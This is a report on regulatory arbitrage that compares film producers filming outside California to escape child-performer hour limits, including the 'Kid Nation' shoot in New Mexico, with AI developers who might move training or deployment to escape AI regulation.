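# Filming out of state to avoid child-performer limits, and whether AI developers can escape rules the same way

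## How moving elsewhere can defeat a rule

Regulatory arbitrage is the practice of arranging an activity so that it falls under a weaker rule, usually by choosing where to carry it out or through whom. Film producers have faced accusations of it over child performers. California limits the hours a child may work on a set, so a producer with a nine-year-old star can film the lead for only a short time each day, while another state may allow longer. A company that develops artificial intelligence (AI) can face a similar choice when it plans a months-long computation to produce a new model. The law at home may require safety tests or restrict the data the company can use, while another country requires less. The producer and the developer can each obey the strict rule or move the work elsewhere. Whether moving exempts them from the rule depends on what made it apply to them.

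AI training is the computation that produces a model from data. Weights are the numbers learned in training, stored as files, that make up the model. Deployment is making a model available for use, inside a company or to the public. Inference is running a trained model to answer a request. A developer can train a model, store its weights, deploy it and run inference in different countries. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) notes that porting a model from one jurisdiction to another is trivial. The legality of training or deploying it may still change at the border. A film shoot is harder to divide between places because the camera, the crew and the child have to be together at the same time.

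### Avoidance and evasion

Murray (2026), in *The Offshore Origins of Regulatory Arbitrage*, traces the term "regulatory arbitrage" to discussions of offshore finance in the era of deregulation, and argues that using it for almost any legal avoidance, as people now do, feeds a fatalist view that all regulation is futile. Pollman (2019), in *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits*, offers a narrower test through an example from the legal scholar Victor Fleischer, in which a company would do better as a Delaware corporation but incorporates in Bermuda to save tax. The company's business is the same either way, but the law treats it differently. By that test, a producer who goes to Utah for the canyons is not engaged in arbitrage, even if the child ends up working longer hours there. A producer who would otherwise have shot the same scenes on a Los Angeles soundstage may well be. Outsiders often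 cannot tell the two apart, because most locations have several attractions.

Firms can also avoid a rule without moving, by exploiting the difference between two legal categories in the same place. Scholars call this categorical arbitrage, as distinct from jurisdictional arbitrage. When the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, seed producers made similar plants using radiation and mutagenic chemicals, which the rules did not count as genetic modification. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) cites this episode as a precedent for what AI firms might do.

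Avoidance means legally arranging things so that a rule doesn't apply, as a producer does by shooting in a state with looser limits on children's working hours than California's. If the producer instead keeps the child on a California set past the limit and falsifies the time sheets, that is evasion, because the rule still applies. The legal scholar Leo Katz coined the word "avoision" for the grey area between the two. Yew and colleagues place conduct in that area if it complies with the letter of the law, runs against the law's purpose and makes economic sense.

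Firms do not always know whether a state's law covers what they do elsewhere. In a suit under an Illinois law that protects biometric data, Google argued that the statute did not reach conduct in the cloud and on remote servers. The district court refused to dismiss the case. It looked instead to the photographs the data came from, which Illinois residents had taken and uploaded through an Illinois internet address.

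### What ties a firm to a rule

That dispute was about a law's scope, a question that belongs to the field called the conflict of laws. *Managing Regulatory Arbitrage* (Riles, 2014) gives the example of a bank in London and a bank in the Cayman Islands that sign a contract over the internet about assets in Singapore. Which law governs depends on a connecting factor, the fact that brings someone under a particular law. Five connecting factors cover the film and AI cases.

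| The rule applies because of | To escape, a film producer must change | To escape, an AI developer must change |
|---|---|---|
| the place of the activity | the location of the shoot | the location of the training run or the servers |
| the residence of the protected person | the child's home, or the choice of child | the people whose data it uses or whom it serves |
| the seat or identity of the actor | the company that makes the film | the company that trains or offers the model |
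| the market where the product is sold | the audience, by giving up release there | the customers, by giving up sales there |
| control of a needed input | the supplier of that input | the supplier of its chips, or its way of getting access to them |

If a rule depends only on where an activity takes place, a firm can escape it by moving the activity while keeping its offices and customers where they are. Facing restrictive American rules on drone flights and long waits for test permits, Amazon moved drone research to Canada and Britain and kept its American business. The firm's home country can still suffer the harm from an activity carried out abroad. The insurer AIG had its main office in New York, but traders at a London subsidiary made the deals that nearly destroyed the company in 2008. Riles recounts that US insurance and finance regulators had little control over that trading, although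 American taxpayers were exposed to a bill of $182 billion.

When a law applies based on where the protected person is, as in the Illinois suit, a firm can't avoid it by moving equipment. The firm would have to deal with people elsewhere, or the protected people would have to move.

A business can move to another jurisdiction almost entirely on paper. Before the EU's new privacy law took effect, Facebook rewrote its terms so that its US headquarters, instead of its Irish office, would handle the data of 1.5 billion users. After litigation in the Netherlands, the owners of the file-sharing service Kazaa sold it to a company incorporated in Vanuatu, a Pacific island state that had no copyright law. Pollman cites both cases as examples of how easily technology firms can move intangible assets.

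Rules tied to a market are harder to escape by moving, because a company must also give up its customers there. *Beyond Training* (2026) explains that a national regulator has no authority over a foreign AI company as such, but can bind one that sells or operates in its territory. The EU's AI Act works largely in this way. A 2024 post on the University of Oxford Faculty of Law's blog argues that states where companies deploy AI can also jointly set standards for how developers elsewhere build it.

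A rule can also control an input to production. Export controls, for example, require a government licence before listed goods or technology, such as advanced chips, can go to certain countries or users. A developer that moves its office, staff and customers still needs the chips. To escape the control, it would have to find another supplier or a way to use the chips without buying them.

### The decision to move

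For a firm that thinks only about money, the choice reduces to an inequality. Moving pays if

C + D > M + S + (p × F)

C is the compliance cost the firm saves by moving, measured as the difference between the two places, so the saving is smaller than it seems if the destination has rules of its own. D is the value of the delay the firm avoids, such as the shooting days a producer would lose to a child's limited hours, or the time a developer would spend waiting for approval while competitors release their models.

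M, the cost of moving, includes freight, rent and everything the firm leaves behind. Pollman asks why firms don't exploit more of the many differences between laws, and finds that much of the reason is what they would have to give up. Laws come bundled with one another and with skilled workers, investors, a brand and the places where executives want to live. When Amazon held a contest for its second headquarters, many cities offered lucrative deals, but it picked the Washington and New York areas, which are among the most expensive in the country. A film crew that comes home after the shoot gives up much less than a company that relocates for good.

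S stands for the sales lost by moving. If a rule covers where the activity happens, S can be zero, because a film shot in another state still plays in Los Angeles cinemas. S may be the largest term under a market rule, which covers where the product is sold.

The last term is the probability of a penalty, p, times its size, F. For clean avoidance, p is close to zero. In the grey area, it depends on how a court will read the statute. F includes more than fines. In 2017 London's transport authority refused Uber a new licence, partly because of Greyball, software that Uber companies had used in other places to evade enforcement by showing officials a fake version of the app. Uber won the licence back in 2018, for a shorter period than normal and with new oversight. Pollman says Uber had lost its social licence, meaning the public's tolerance of the business. She adds that the threat of this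 loss restrains a firm only if the public can see what the firm is doing, so the expected penalty is lower for arbitrage that goes unnoticed.

The inequality compares moving with obeying, but a firm can also try to get the rule changed. Uber classified its drivers as contractors to avoid employment law, but taxi laws were hostile to its business nearly everywhere, so it had no good place to move and worked to change those laws. A firm may also threaten to leave. The threat is easy to make, and it is most effective when lawmakers believe the firm would be better off moving than obeying.

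### A race to the bottom, or to the top

When many firms can profit by moving, a state that loses film shoots or data centres may relax its rules to win them back, and its neighbour may then relax further. This process, in which governments weaken their rules in turn to attract or keep business, is called a race to the bottom. Bradford (2014) argues in *Exporting Standards* that ease of relocation triggers the race, but is sceptical about how often it happens. Firms did not move in large numbers to countries with lax pollution rules, and higher corporate taxes did not drive capital away on a large scale.

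The opposite prediction is called the California effect. Companies that want to sell in California must meet its strict consumer and environmental standards, and making one version of a product is often cheaper than making two, so they make the strict version for everyone. The Brussels effect is the same mechanism applied to the EU market, and Bradford sets out five conditions for it. The jurisdiction needs a big market, the capacity to enforce its rules, and a preference for strict ones. It must regulate something that cannot easily leave, such as consumers rather than capital. Finally, the firm's conduct must be hard to divide between markets, so that keeping separate standards costs more than it saves.

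Air travel shows how dividing an activity can reduce how much of it a rule covers. When the EU first extended its emissions trading scheme to aviation, an airline flying from San Francisco to London needed permits for the whole trip, although only about nine percent of the emissions fell within EU airspace. The airline could in principle have stopped on an Atlantic island, so that only the last leg counted. But the longer flight would have been worth less to passengers, so the airline would still have lost something by avoiding the rule.

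Labour rules are different, and Bradford's discussion of them comes close to the film cases. A corporation can easily keep different working hours in different countries, so strict labour rules apply only to work done where they are in force and do not spread. California's limits on child performers are rules of this type. Although California's product standards gave the California effect its name, its limits on film-set hours are unlikely to spread to other places, and the state has some reason to fear losing the work.

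Whether AI developers can escape a rule by moving therefore depends on how lawmakers write it. If a rule covers only training within a territory, and developers can still sell models there that they trained elsewhere, they have a reason to leave. A rule that covers models sold in the territory removes most of that incentive, but it does not necessarily become the standard elsewhere. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) presents the conditions for that spread as a decision tree: the EU rule must be stricter than others, the firm must choose to stay in the EU market, and it must then prefer one compliant product for all markets to a separate EU version. The evidence so far is mixed. In an analysis of almost 3,000 companies, nearly half of those that cited the AI Act in their disclosures had headquarters outside the EU, according to *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels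 Effect?*, an opinion article in The Brussels Times. But citing a law does not show that a company applies it worldwide, and the same article notes that some American firms responded to earlier EU technology laws with Europe-only versions of their services.

A race to the bottom also requires somewhere with lax rules. OpenAI has predicted that developers will move their work to countries that supervise them lightly. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) answers that China, the rival usually in view, has had binding rules on generative AI since 2023, and that Baidu had to hold back its chatbot for roughly six months while regulators finished a security assessment. This weakens the claim that China is lax, but it doesn't rule out developers moving to smaller countries that want data centres and have few rules.

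### Governments and firms in one game

The California and Brussels effects assume a strict rule already exists. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold model AI regulation as a sequential game in which governments also make choices. A government first decides whether to regulate. Companies then comply or evade, which in this model includes what this report calls avoidance. The government may tolerate evasion or step up enforcement, for instance with an extraterritorial rule, which applies to conduct outside its territory. Finally, companies may leave the market, as Google did in China when it would not comply with censorship. A country can end up with no rule, general compliance, partial evasion or companies withdrawing.

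*AI regulation* (Lancieri and colleagues, 2025) describes four possible outcomes when many countries regulate at once. Countries may keep their own regimes and accept some arbitrage. They may harmonise their rules by treaty or mutual recognition, which removes the differences that make arbitrage possible but is slow and politically hard. One large market may impose its standard on the rest, as in the Brussels effect. Or each country may insist on full control, until companies have to build separate products or abandon some markets. Governments and companies must therefore weigh the risk of arbitrage against the risk of fragmentation. The paper predicts that some countries with similar interests will form clubs, despite a general drift towards isolation.

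The model also allows for capture, in which regulation comes to reflect the wishes of the regulated companies more than the public interest. Firms can achieve this by playing governments off against one another, and those that succeed don't need to move. Lancieri and colleagues think the French developer Mistral partly succeeded in the EU, and that American technology companies have done so in the United States.

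Their own 2025 forecast was "strategic fragmentation," in which countries would assert control over what matters most to them, such as computing infrastructure or training data, and cooperate selectively elsewhere. They read President Trump's January 2025 order on AI, which rescinded several of the previous administration's safety measures, as a possible invitation to companies to shift operations to the United States. Europe had not yet responded. In June 2026 the European Parliament voted for a package that loosened the AI Act. *The Omnibus AI package weakens EU artificial intelligence regulation*, from the Polish Institute of International Affairs, attributes this step to pressure from Washington and American technology companies.

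Some of that pressure had little to do with anyone relocating. CEPA's *Is the Brussels Effect Fading?* reports that when the European Commission first proposed the changes, the US commerce secretary told European officials that the proposal did not go far enough and that relief from steel and aluminium tariffs would depend on further digital reforms. A large market can hold firms to a strict rule only as long as its own government keeps the rule, and a trading partner's tariffs may do more to make that government change it than a developer's relocation would. Lancieri and colleagues had described a similar outcome as the real danger, in which rules would converge after all, but on terms the companies had written.

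## California's child-performer limits and shoots outside the state

California limits how long a child may stay on a film set and how much of that time the child may work. On a school day, a ten-year-old may be on set for nine hours, including five of work, three of lessons and one of rest. The limits rise with age. The figures below come from the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Working Hours of Minors*.

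| Age | Longest stay on set | Work on a school day | School and rest | Work when school is out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 days to 6 months | 2 hours | 20 minutes | no set hours | 20 minutes |
| 6 months to 2 years | 4 hours | 2 hours | rest for the remaining time | 2 hours |
| 2 to 6 years | 6 hours | 3 hours | rest or lessons for the remaining time | 3 hours |
| 6 to 9 years | 8 hours | 4 hours | at least 3 hours of school, up to 1 of rest | 6 hours |
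| 9 to 16 years | 9 hours | 5 hours | at least 3 hours of school, at least 1 of rest | 7 hours |
| 16 to 18 years | 10 hours | 6 hours | at least 3 hours of school, 1 of rest | 8 hours |

*Entertainment Industry* (2022), a digest of the rules from the state's labour agency, gives further details on working hours. A meal break can add half an hour to the day. Twelve hours must pass between the child's dismissal and the next day's call, and travel from the studio to a location counts as work. State law also limits children to eight hours of work a day and 48 a week, and bars them from working before 5 a.m. or after 10 p.m. on the night before a school day.

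The hours in the table apply to children who are tutored on set. For a child who attends an ordinary school, the agency subtracts six hours from the permitted stay, which leaves a ten-year-old three hours on a school day. It subtracts six hours even if the school lets the child out early, so a producer can't get more time with the child by arranging a short school day.

Both the child and the company need permits. A child's permit normally lasts six months, and a school must first vouch for the child's record and attendance. The company must show that it has insurance for injured workers. The agency refuses permits if the setting is unsuitable, if the conditions would harm the child's health or if the work would interfere with schooling.

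Studio teachers, whom the state certifies after an examination on child labour law, do most of the day-to-day enforcement. The California Department of Industrial Relations' *Use of Studio Teachers* requires one for every ten children under 16, or every twenty on weekends and in school holidays. The teacher gives lessons, tracks the children's working hours, and looks after their health, safety and morals. Under the California Code of Regulations' *Studio Teacher's Authority*, a teacher who judges conditions dangerous may keep a child off the set or take the child away. The company can appeal immediately to the Labor Commissioner.

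According to the Los Angeles Times' *Studio Teachers*, the producer pays the teacher's salary, which is awkward because the teacher may have to stop the shoot. To protect teachers, the California Code of Regulations allows the state to revoke the permit of a company that fires or penalises a studio teacher for complaining about dangerous conditions or stopping a child's work.

Losing the permit is probably a bigger worry than the fines. Under an older version of the California Labor Code, *Minors* (2009), working a child for more than eight hours in a day was a misdemeanour punishable by a fine of $500 to $1,000, up to 60 days in jail, or both. Civil penalties for the most serious violations reached $10,000. *Motion Picture Production in California* (Jones, 2002), a report for the state legislature, cites an industry estimate that a typical feature film shooting in Los Angeles spent about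 $200,000 a day in 2000–01. A producer who weighed only the fine against the cost of another shooting day would keep filming.

Neither the teacher nor the commissioner can waive the minimum standards. The commissioner may let a child work earlier or later than usual if the company asks 48 hours ahead, but may not lengthen the child's day. A producer who wants more hours from a child therefore has to get the regulation changed or film somewhere else.

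### Fifty states, no federal limit

Filming outside California can help a production avoid limits on child performers because no federal limit applies. The Fair Labor Standards Act, the main federal law on wages and hours, restricts child labour but exempts "any child employed as an actor or performer" in film, theatre, radio or television, according to the text on FindLaw. The U.S. Department of Labor explains that federal caps on children's daily hours and late work therefore do not cover child actors.

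That leaves state law, which varies widely. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Table of Child Entertainment Provisions*, last revised in January 2023, lists 33 states as regulating child entertainment and 17 as not regulating it. It shows no provisions for Utah, Mississippi or New Hampshire. South Carolina exempts film actors from its child labour rules, and Oklahoma applies none of its child labour laws to young entertainers, whom it treats as independent workers with agents.

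The count of 33 overstates how many states limit hours. The 33 include Wyoming, which lets minors of any age perform in films, and Virginia, whose child labour provisions do not cover film actors. Indiana lifts its hour limits for child actors if the production meets certain conditions, and officials in Minnesota and Missouri can waive their states' limits. Alaska normally requires a studio teacher but drops the requirement if the producer shows the work is safe.

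A union contract can bind a producer in a state with no limits of its own, but it doesn't cover non-union productions there. The main film agreement of SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, has a section on minors in which producers accept duties towards a child's health, safety and education. For union commercials, XR's payroll guide *Working with Minors* gives a limit of eight hours a day for children over six.

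### Section 11756: taking a child to another state

California has tried to carry its child-performer limits beyond its own territory. Section 11756 of the California Code of Regulations, *Employers Taking Minors of Compulsory School Age from California*, keeps the state's child labour laws in force on some shoots elsewhere, and specifically requires a studio teacher there. Four conditions must hold together:

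- the child lives in California;
- the employer is in the entertainment industry and has its location in California;
- the employer takes the child from California to work on location in another state;
- the child goes under a contract made in California.

This extraterritorial rule applies only when several connecting factors are all present, which makes it easier to escape because a producer needs to avoid only one.

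The simplest way to avoid California's limits on an out-of-state shoot is to cast a child who lives outside California. Section 11756 does not cover a Los Angeles company that shoots in Utah with a Utah child, even if everyone else on the set is from California. The section does not define residence, so a family that rents a flat in Los Angeles for a few months of auditions would be a borderline case.

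The employer's location can also be disputed. Producers often set up a separate company for each film. If a company with its only office in Atlanta hires the child, it can argue that it is not a California employer, whoever owns it. That would be a move on paper, much like Facebook's transfer of its users' data from its Irish office to its American one. It is uncertain whether a court would accept this argument, since the studio behind the company may still be making the decisions in Los Angeles.

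Producers could try to avoid the contract condition in similar ways. If a New York agent negotiates the deal and the parents sign it while visiting Nevada, the parties may not have made the contract in California.

The regulation's phrase "another state" most naturally means another American state, which leaves out Canada. But the labour agency's digest describes the rule as covering work "outside of the state", and the California Department of Industrial Relations' one-page chart, *Entertainment Industry*, describes it as covering work outside California. Under the agency's reading, a California company that took a California child to Vancouver would still owe the child a studio teacher and a five-hour working day, neither of which the literal text would require. The producer would have the stronger argument, because a summary does not change the wording of a regulation.

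A rule that depends on only one fact, such as where the child lives, is harder to avoid. Employers must put 15 percent of a California child's gross pay into a trust account, and the payroll firm Extreme Reach advises that this applies to children who live in the state "even if working elsewhere". The location of the company and the place of the contract don't matter, so a producer who wanted to avoid the rule would have to cast a child who lives outside California.

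Reported cases of California enforcing section 11756 against a shoot in another state are hard to find. This does not prove that the rule goes unenforced, because under the 2009 Labor Code an employer who contests a citation gets an informal hearing within the agency, and a dispute settled there may leave little public record. But enforcing the rule in another state is clearly difficult. The same code lets school attendance officers enter workplaces in their own districts, which does not help with a shoot elsewhere. In practice, the rule depends on the studio teacher who travels with the child and on the company's wish to keep its permit for the next production.

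An outdated reference in section 11756 is also a small sign of neglect. The section still cites section 11755.1 for the duty to provide a studio teacher, but the state moved that duty to section 11755.2 in 1997.

### An extra hour in 1986, and Georgia's tighter rules

The present wording of section 11756 comes from changes that the labour agency filed on 4 March 1986. The Los Angeles Times' *The State* (1986) reported that children between nine and 16 would be able to work five hours a day, one more than before, which was the change that mattered most to producers. The changes took effect on 3 April, and the agency made them partly to encourage film and television companies to shoot in California.

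California was worried about losing film production. Jones recounts that lawmakers at a 1985 hearing heard that only 56 of the 165 feature films made in the United States the year before had been shot entirely in the state. Texas required no permits and charged no location fees, and New York City provided free police officers for film shoots. The alarm may have been partly misplaced, since researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, found that the state's share of the industry's jobs and payroll had been growing since the early 1970s. Editing, finance and distribution were concentrating there even as filming spread out.

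The extra hour fits the race-to-the-bottom theory. It was a large increase, giving the children it covered a quarter more working time. But the change was limited, since the children kept their three hours of school, and the same package introduced the current text of California's out-of-state rule and a new section on the studio teacher's powers. There is no good evidence that the extra hour kept any production in the state.

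In 2018 Georgia revised its rules for child performers, and the new ones "closely mirror California", according to *Rules & Laws*, a 2021 summary by the industry service Children in Film. Companies must register with the state and get approval for each location in advance. They also need a child labour coordinator, who records hours and reports violations to the state, and a studio teacher for any child aged four or older with more than one day of guaranteed work. Unlike California, Georgia does not let minors who have finished high school work as adults.

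Georgia adopted its new child-performer rules after years of rapid growth in its film industry. Variety's *Hollywood's Mass Exodus* (2026) reports that production in the state peaked in 2022, four years after the rules changed, and has since fallen by nearly half. Klowden and Waddoups's *A Hollywood Reset* (2025) attributes the fall to a shortage of skilled crew for big films, an expensive 2023 agreement with the local Teamsters union, and long delays in paying tax credits. It does not list child-performer rules as a cause. A few child-led productions may have gone elsewhere unnoticed, but the rules did not drive most production out of the state.

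Georgia could perhaps be strict without losing many productions, because it had the largest film tax credit programme in the country. A producer who came for the money was unlikely to leave because the state required a studio teacher. The change removed one of the most attractive destinations for producers who wanted children to work longer hours. They could still go to Utah or South Carolina, but they would have to give up Georgia's credits.

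### Why productions leave California

Runaway production is film or television work that leaves Hollywood for another state or country. Jones separates creative runaways, which go abroad for the setting or because a director or actor wants to, from economic ones, which go to save money. She cites a 1999 study for the actors' and directors' unions that counted 285 economic runaways among 1,075 American film and television productions in 1998. Canada received 232 of those runaways. An economic runaway is not necessarily regulatory arbitrage, because a production may move for lower wages or a favorable exchange rate rather than weaker rules.

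Jones lists six causes of the move abroad: globalisation, new technology, studios and skilled crews in other countries, rising costs at home, exchange rates, and wage, tax and financing incentives. She calls their relative importance unresolved. According to the union study, filming in Canada cut direct costs by about 17 to 20 percent, mostly through cheaper crews and other labour below the level of stars and directors. Tax rebates could raise the total saving to 26 percent.

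Variety's June 2026 account is similar but emphasizes subsidies more. Britain alone spent $2.2 billion on film and television subsidies in 2024. The United States has lost 73,000 production jobs since 2022, two-thirds of them in Los Angeles. Producers also complain about the cost of American health insurance and union agreements. Lori McCreary, who made a Civil War series in Romania for at most two-thirds of what it would have cost in the United States, said she did not have to hire cable pullers and other crew she would have needed at home. So producers save money by avoiding some work rules, but the rules they complain about concern adults, and the article does not mention child labour law.

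Nobody appears to have counted the productions that left California because of its child-performer limits. The closest available figure is about subsidies. Klowden and Waddoups found that, over three years, 74 percent of the planned spending on projects that California had refused a tax credit left the state. That figure covers only producers who had applied for the credit, and they may be the most likely to leave without it.

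The limits may still matter for some productions. Most films have no child in a leading role, so a rule that decided the location of a handful of productions would hardly show in a survey of the whole industry. Producers also take into account cost differences that are trivial in most budgets, such as the price of 30 days of filming permits, which Klowden and Waddoups put at $3,724 in Los Angeles and $400 in Atlanta. A short working day for the star can cost far more. A producer who did choose a location so that a ten-year-old could work longer hours would also have good reason to give a different explanation, such as the scenery.

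The revival of "Baywatch" shows how much a production can gain by staying and bargaining. The lifeguard series returned to Los Angeles in March 2026 with $21 million in state support, after its co-creator Greg Bonann considered Australia and South Africa. Officials then told the producers they could not park trucks overnight, light fires or drive on the sand. Elected leaders came to the studio to resolve the problems, and Bonann recalls asking whether they wanted the show there. The actors now drive on the beach, and the production got a 20 percent discount on city parking without asking for it.

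A producer with a child star could not have made the same deal over working hours, because no official has the power to grant a longer day to one production. The 1986 concession was a change to the regulation, and it applied to every company in the state.

### "Little House on the Prairie" goes to Winnipeg

Netflix's new "Little House on the Prairie" has a child in the lead and was filmed outside California, which makes it a natural case for examining the effect of child labour law. NBC's original series, which began in 1974, filmed its prairie scenes in Simi Valley, near Los Angeles. The new series filmed in Winnipeg, in the Canadian province of Manitoba, from June to October 2025, according to Hollywood North Buzz's *Netflix's Little House on the Prairie now streaming filmed in Winnipeg* (2026). Its star, Alice Halsey, was 11 when Frank (2026) interviewed her for *Meet Alice Halsey, Little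 House on the Prairie's New Laura Ingalls*, so she was about ten during the shoot. California's rules would have let her work up to five hours on a school day and up to seven during the summer holidays.

Variety gives ample reasons for choosing Winnipeg. Manitoba offers a 30 percent incentive, and Canada adds a 16 percent labour credit. Costs were lower, the exchange rate was favourable, soundstages were available, and the land around the city looks like the Midwest of the books. None of these reasons involves the star's age. This looks like an ordinary runaway production that would have gone to Winnipeg anyway.

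Manitoba has rules for child performers, although the known ones deal mainly with recruitment. According to Manitoba Employment Standards, an agency needs a licence before it can scout or audition a child under 17, and violations can bring fines as high as $25,000 to $50,000. A child whom an agency promotes also needs a permit, which lets provincial officials check the setting and the supervision.

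Manitoba's limits on child actors' hours are less clear. The province's general rules for young workers set a minimum working age of 13 and limit under-16s to 20 hours in a school week, according to *What you need to know when hiring someone under 18 in Manitoba*, a summary by the Canadian business federation CFIB. The age minimum would have barred Halsey from working at all, so a different arrangement must cover child actors. It is unclear whether that arrangement allowed the producers a longer working day than California would have.

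Other parts of Canada do limit a child actor's day. In British Columbia, where many American productions go, a child under 12 may not work a shift longer than eight hours, according to the law firm Ogletree. California allows a ten-year-old on set for nine hours, but with no more than five hours of work on a school day. A producer who moves a shoot to Vancouver may therefore gain less time with a child than expected.

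### What a longer working day is worth

Limits on a child's working hours could decide where a production films. In an invented example, a film needs 60 hours of camera time from a ten-year-old, and each shooting day costs $150,000. At California's five hours a day, filming the child takes 12 days. In a state that allows ten hours, it takes six, which saves $900,000.

The production has to pay for the trip. Suppose it takes 100 people. Flights and freight cost $150,000, and hotels and meals cost $30,000 a night for the whole group, for six shooting days and two days of travel. The trip then comes to $390,000, and moving leaves the producer $510,000 better off. In general, moving pays if

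w × (H/a − H/b) > T

Here H is the number of hours the child must be on camera, a and b are the hours allowed per day at home and away, w is the cost of a shooting day, and T is the cost of the trip. The two sides are the value of avoided delay and the cost of moving, both of which are terms in the earlier inequality. The other terms in that inequality are close to zero if the shoot falls outside section 11756.

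The result depends heavily on the hours. The table keeps the other invented prices the same and rounds up to whole shooting days.

| Situation | Days in California | Days away | Saving on shooting days | Cost of trip | Result of moving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School term, 10 hours allowed away | 12 | 6 | $900,000 | $390,000 | $510,000 gain |
| School holidays, 10 hours allowed away | 9 | 6 | $450,000 | $390,000 | $60,000 gain |
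| School term, 8 hours allowed away | 12 | 8 | $600,000 | $450,000 | $150,000 gain |
| School term, section 11756 applies | 12 | 12 | none | $570,000 | $570,000 loss |

If the producer films in the summer, most of the gain disappears. If section 11756 applies and the producer obeys it, the production pays for a long trip and gets no extra time with the child. Good scheduling also reduces the benefit, because a crew can film the adult actors while the child is in lessons. If the crew uses half the extra California days this way, the best-case gain falls from $510,000 to $60,000. Low-budget productions have less reason to go, since even in the best case the trip loses money if a shooting day costs less than $65,000.

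Subsidies can easily be worth more than the child's longer day. A producer who moves the whole film and spends $10 million on items that qualify for a 30 percent credit gets $3 million, almost six times the gain from the extra hours. A producer who cares only about money would usually choose the place with the best credit and treat any extra hours as a bonus.

That changes if the child is in nearly every scene for months, which leaves the crew few other scenes to film while the child is at school. For 600 hours of camera time, the move saves 60 shooting days, worth $9 million, and the trip costs about $2 million. The net gain of roughly $7 million is more than twice the credit. Few dramas depend that much on one child, but a reality programme with an all-child cast may depend that much on its children, as CBS's "Kid Nation" did in 2007.

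## Kid Nation in New Mexico, 2007

From 1 April to 10 May 2007, the American network CBS filmed 40 children aged 8 to 15 on a ranch near Santa Fe, New Mexico, for the reality series "Kid Nation". Their task was to turn a ghost town into a working society without help from adults. Film companies had built most of the town as a set on the ruins of a real settlement, Bonanza City. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Is child exploitation legal in ‘Kid Nation’?*, the children competed in four teams every three days, and the results decided their jobs. The winners could do as they liked, the second team ran the shops, the third cooked and the last cleaned the town. A council of four children regularly awarded a gold star worth $20,000, and each child was due $5,000 for taking part.

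The children were on camera for more than 14 hours at a stretch, seven days a week, according to TVWeek's *The Founding of ‘Kid Nation’* (2007). A crew member said the crew woke the children at 7 a.m. and sometimes filmed until midnight. Those hours include evenings when the children relaxed in the saloon over root beer, and the children said they chose their own bedtimes. The main legal dispute became how much of the filming time counted as work.

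The shoot took place during term time without studio teachers, and parents had to arrange for their children to catch up. In the Los Angeles Times' *State attorney probing ‘Kid’ show*, a 12-year-old from Boston described missing 19 days of school. She left the school's rolls and enrolled again afterwards, so she had no work to make up. No parents stayed, but CBS had paramedics, a paediatrician and a child psychologist on site. In The A.V. Club's *Bonanza City, revisited*, participant Laurel McGoff recalls more than 200 adults at the shoot, including a counsellor for every five children.

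California's limits would have ruled out the "Kid Nation" schedule of 14 hours a day for 40 days. Under the state's limit on work, a ten-year-old would have needed 112 school days to work those 560 hours. Adding days would not have been enough to comply, because the children slept on the set and California requires child performers to leave it every day. The producers needed a place without such limits, or a way to argue that the children were not working.

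### The law before and after June 2007

New Mexico already had a child labour law when filming began. The New Mexico Legislature's *Senate Bill 175* (2007), a marked-up bill amending that law, shows that the earlier law barred children under 14 from working during school hours. At other times they needed a permit and could normally work up to eight hours a day, but never after 9 p.m. If those limits covered "Kid Nation", the production broke them for most of its cast.

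Film work appears to have been exempt. Tiffany Starr-Salcido, a specialist in children's workplace rights at the state labour department, told TVWeek that nothing in the statutes stopped a production from working a child ten hours a day. The magazine's description of this as a federal loophole is misleading, because New Mexico could have set its own limits, as California does. State officials disagreed about how much the exemption covered, and by August some were saying that the producers had needed work permits or waivers for the children.

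The final act, the New Mexico Legislature's *SCORC/SPAC/SB 175*, kept performers under 16 exempt from the ordinary permit and hours rules but set separate limits for them. The table compares the rules for a child aged 9 to 13.

| | New Mexico, ordinary work before the act | New Mexico, performers under the act | California, performers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest day | normally 8 hours of work | 9 hours, including school | 9 hours on set, with up to 5 of work on a school day |
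| Latest finish | 9 p.m. | 10 p.m. before a school day, otherwise midnight | 10 p.m. before a school day |
| School days | no work during school hours | employer provides a teacher | employer provides a teacher, with at least 3 hours of lessons |
| Work permit | required | not required | required |

The act also requires employers to put 15 percent of a child's earnings into a trust account if the contract is worth at least $1,000. Its limits on hours are looser than California's because it sets no minimum time for lessons. *Fiscal Impact Report* (Lucero, 2007), an analysis for the legislature, describes another concern from a state commission, that the bill might let an employer keep a child on set for up to 19 hours if the child did not "labor" beyond the daily limit.

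"Kid Nation" did not cause the change. Lucero's analysis dates from 6 February 2007, almost two months before filming began, and lists three other bills on child labour in film from the same session. The change was meant to bring state law into line with the guidelines of the Screen Actors Guild, the film actors' union. The act took effect on 15 June, ninety days after the legislature adjourned, according to Justia's *2021 New Mexico Statutes* (2021). Lawmakers must therefore have passed it by mid-March.

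New Mexico lawmakers passed the act before filming started, but it took effect about three months later, five weeks after the crew had finished. TVWeek wrongly dated its passage to 1 July, and O'Leary, in *Are The Kids All Right?*, mistakenly asked why the state had waited until production was over. CBS had spent six months vetting the plan with lawyers and labour experts, who could easily have found the bill, but there is no evidence that it chose its filming dates to avoid the act.

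### "Participants", not employees

CBS relied on more than the gap in film law. Lawyers for Good TV, the production company owned by the show's creator, Tom Forman, told the state that the children were not actors but "volunteer contestants/participants" who needed no work permits, according to Baker, in *On a soon-to-be aired reality show, children are the focus*. CBS's lawyers argued that the $5,000 was not a wage because it did not pay for specific tasks. Forman compared the production to a summer camp. He told TVWeek that every legal document for the show was based on the idea that the children were living while the crew taped them.

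The two defences are hard to reconcile. A producer who relies on an exemption for performers concedes that the children are performing. If the children are only taking part in an experience, that exemption does not cover them, and the legal question is whether their activities count as labour. The producers were trying to benefit from both where they filmed and how the children's activities were classified.

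The contract also weakened the claim that the children ran their own lives. Wyatt reports in *‘Kid Nation’ Parents Gave Show Free Rein* that they had to do whatever the producers told them, at any hour, or risk expulsion. The contract also said that taking part was not employment and that labour law did not apply. Anjay Ajodha, who sat on the first council, told The A.V. Club that when two boys spray-painted the town, producers had given them both the paint and the idea.

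Mark Andrejevic, a scholar of reality television, defined work as submitting to an employer's conditions so that the employer can make a profit. By that definition the children were plainly working. Forman answered that they were participating, like everyone else who appears on reality shows. That fairly described industry practice, but those shows usually cast adults. Children have more need of a law that protects them even when they or their parents consent.

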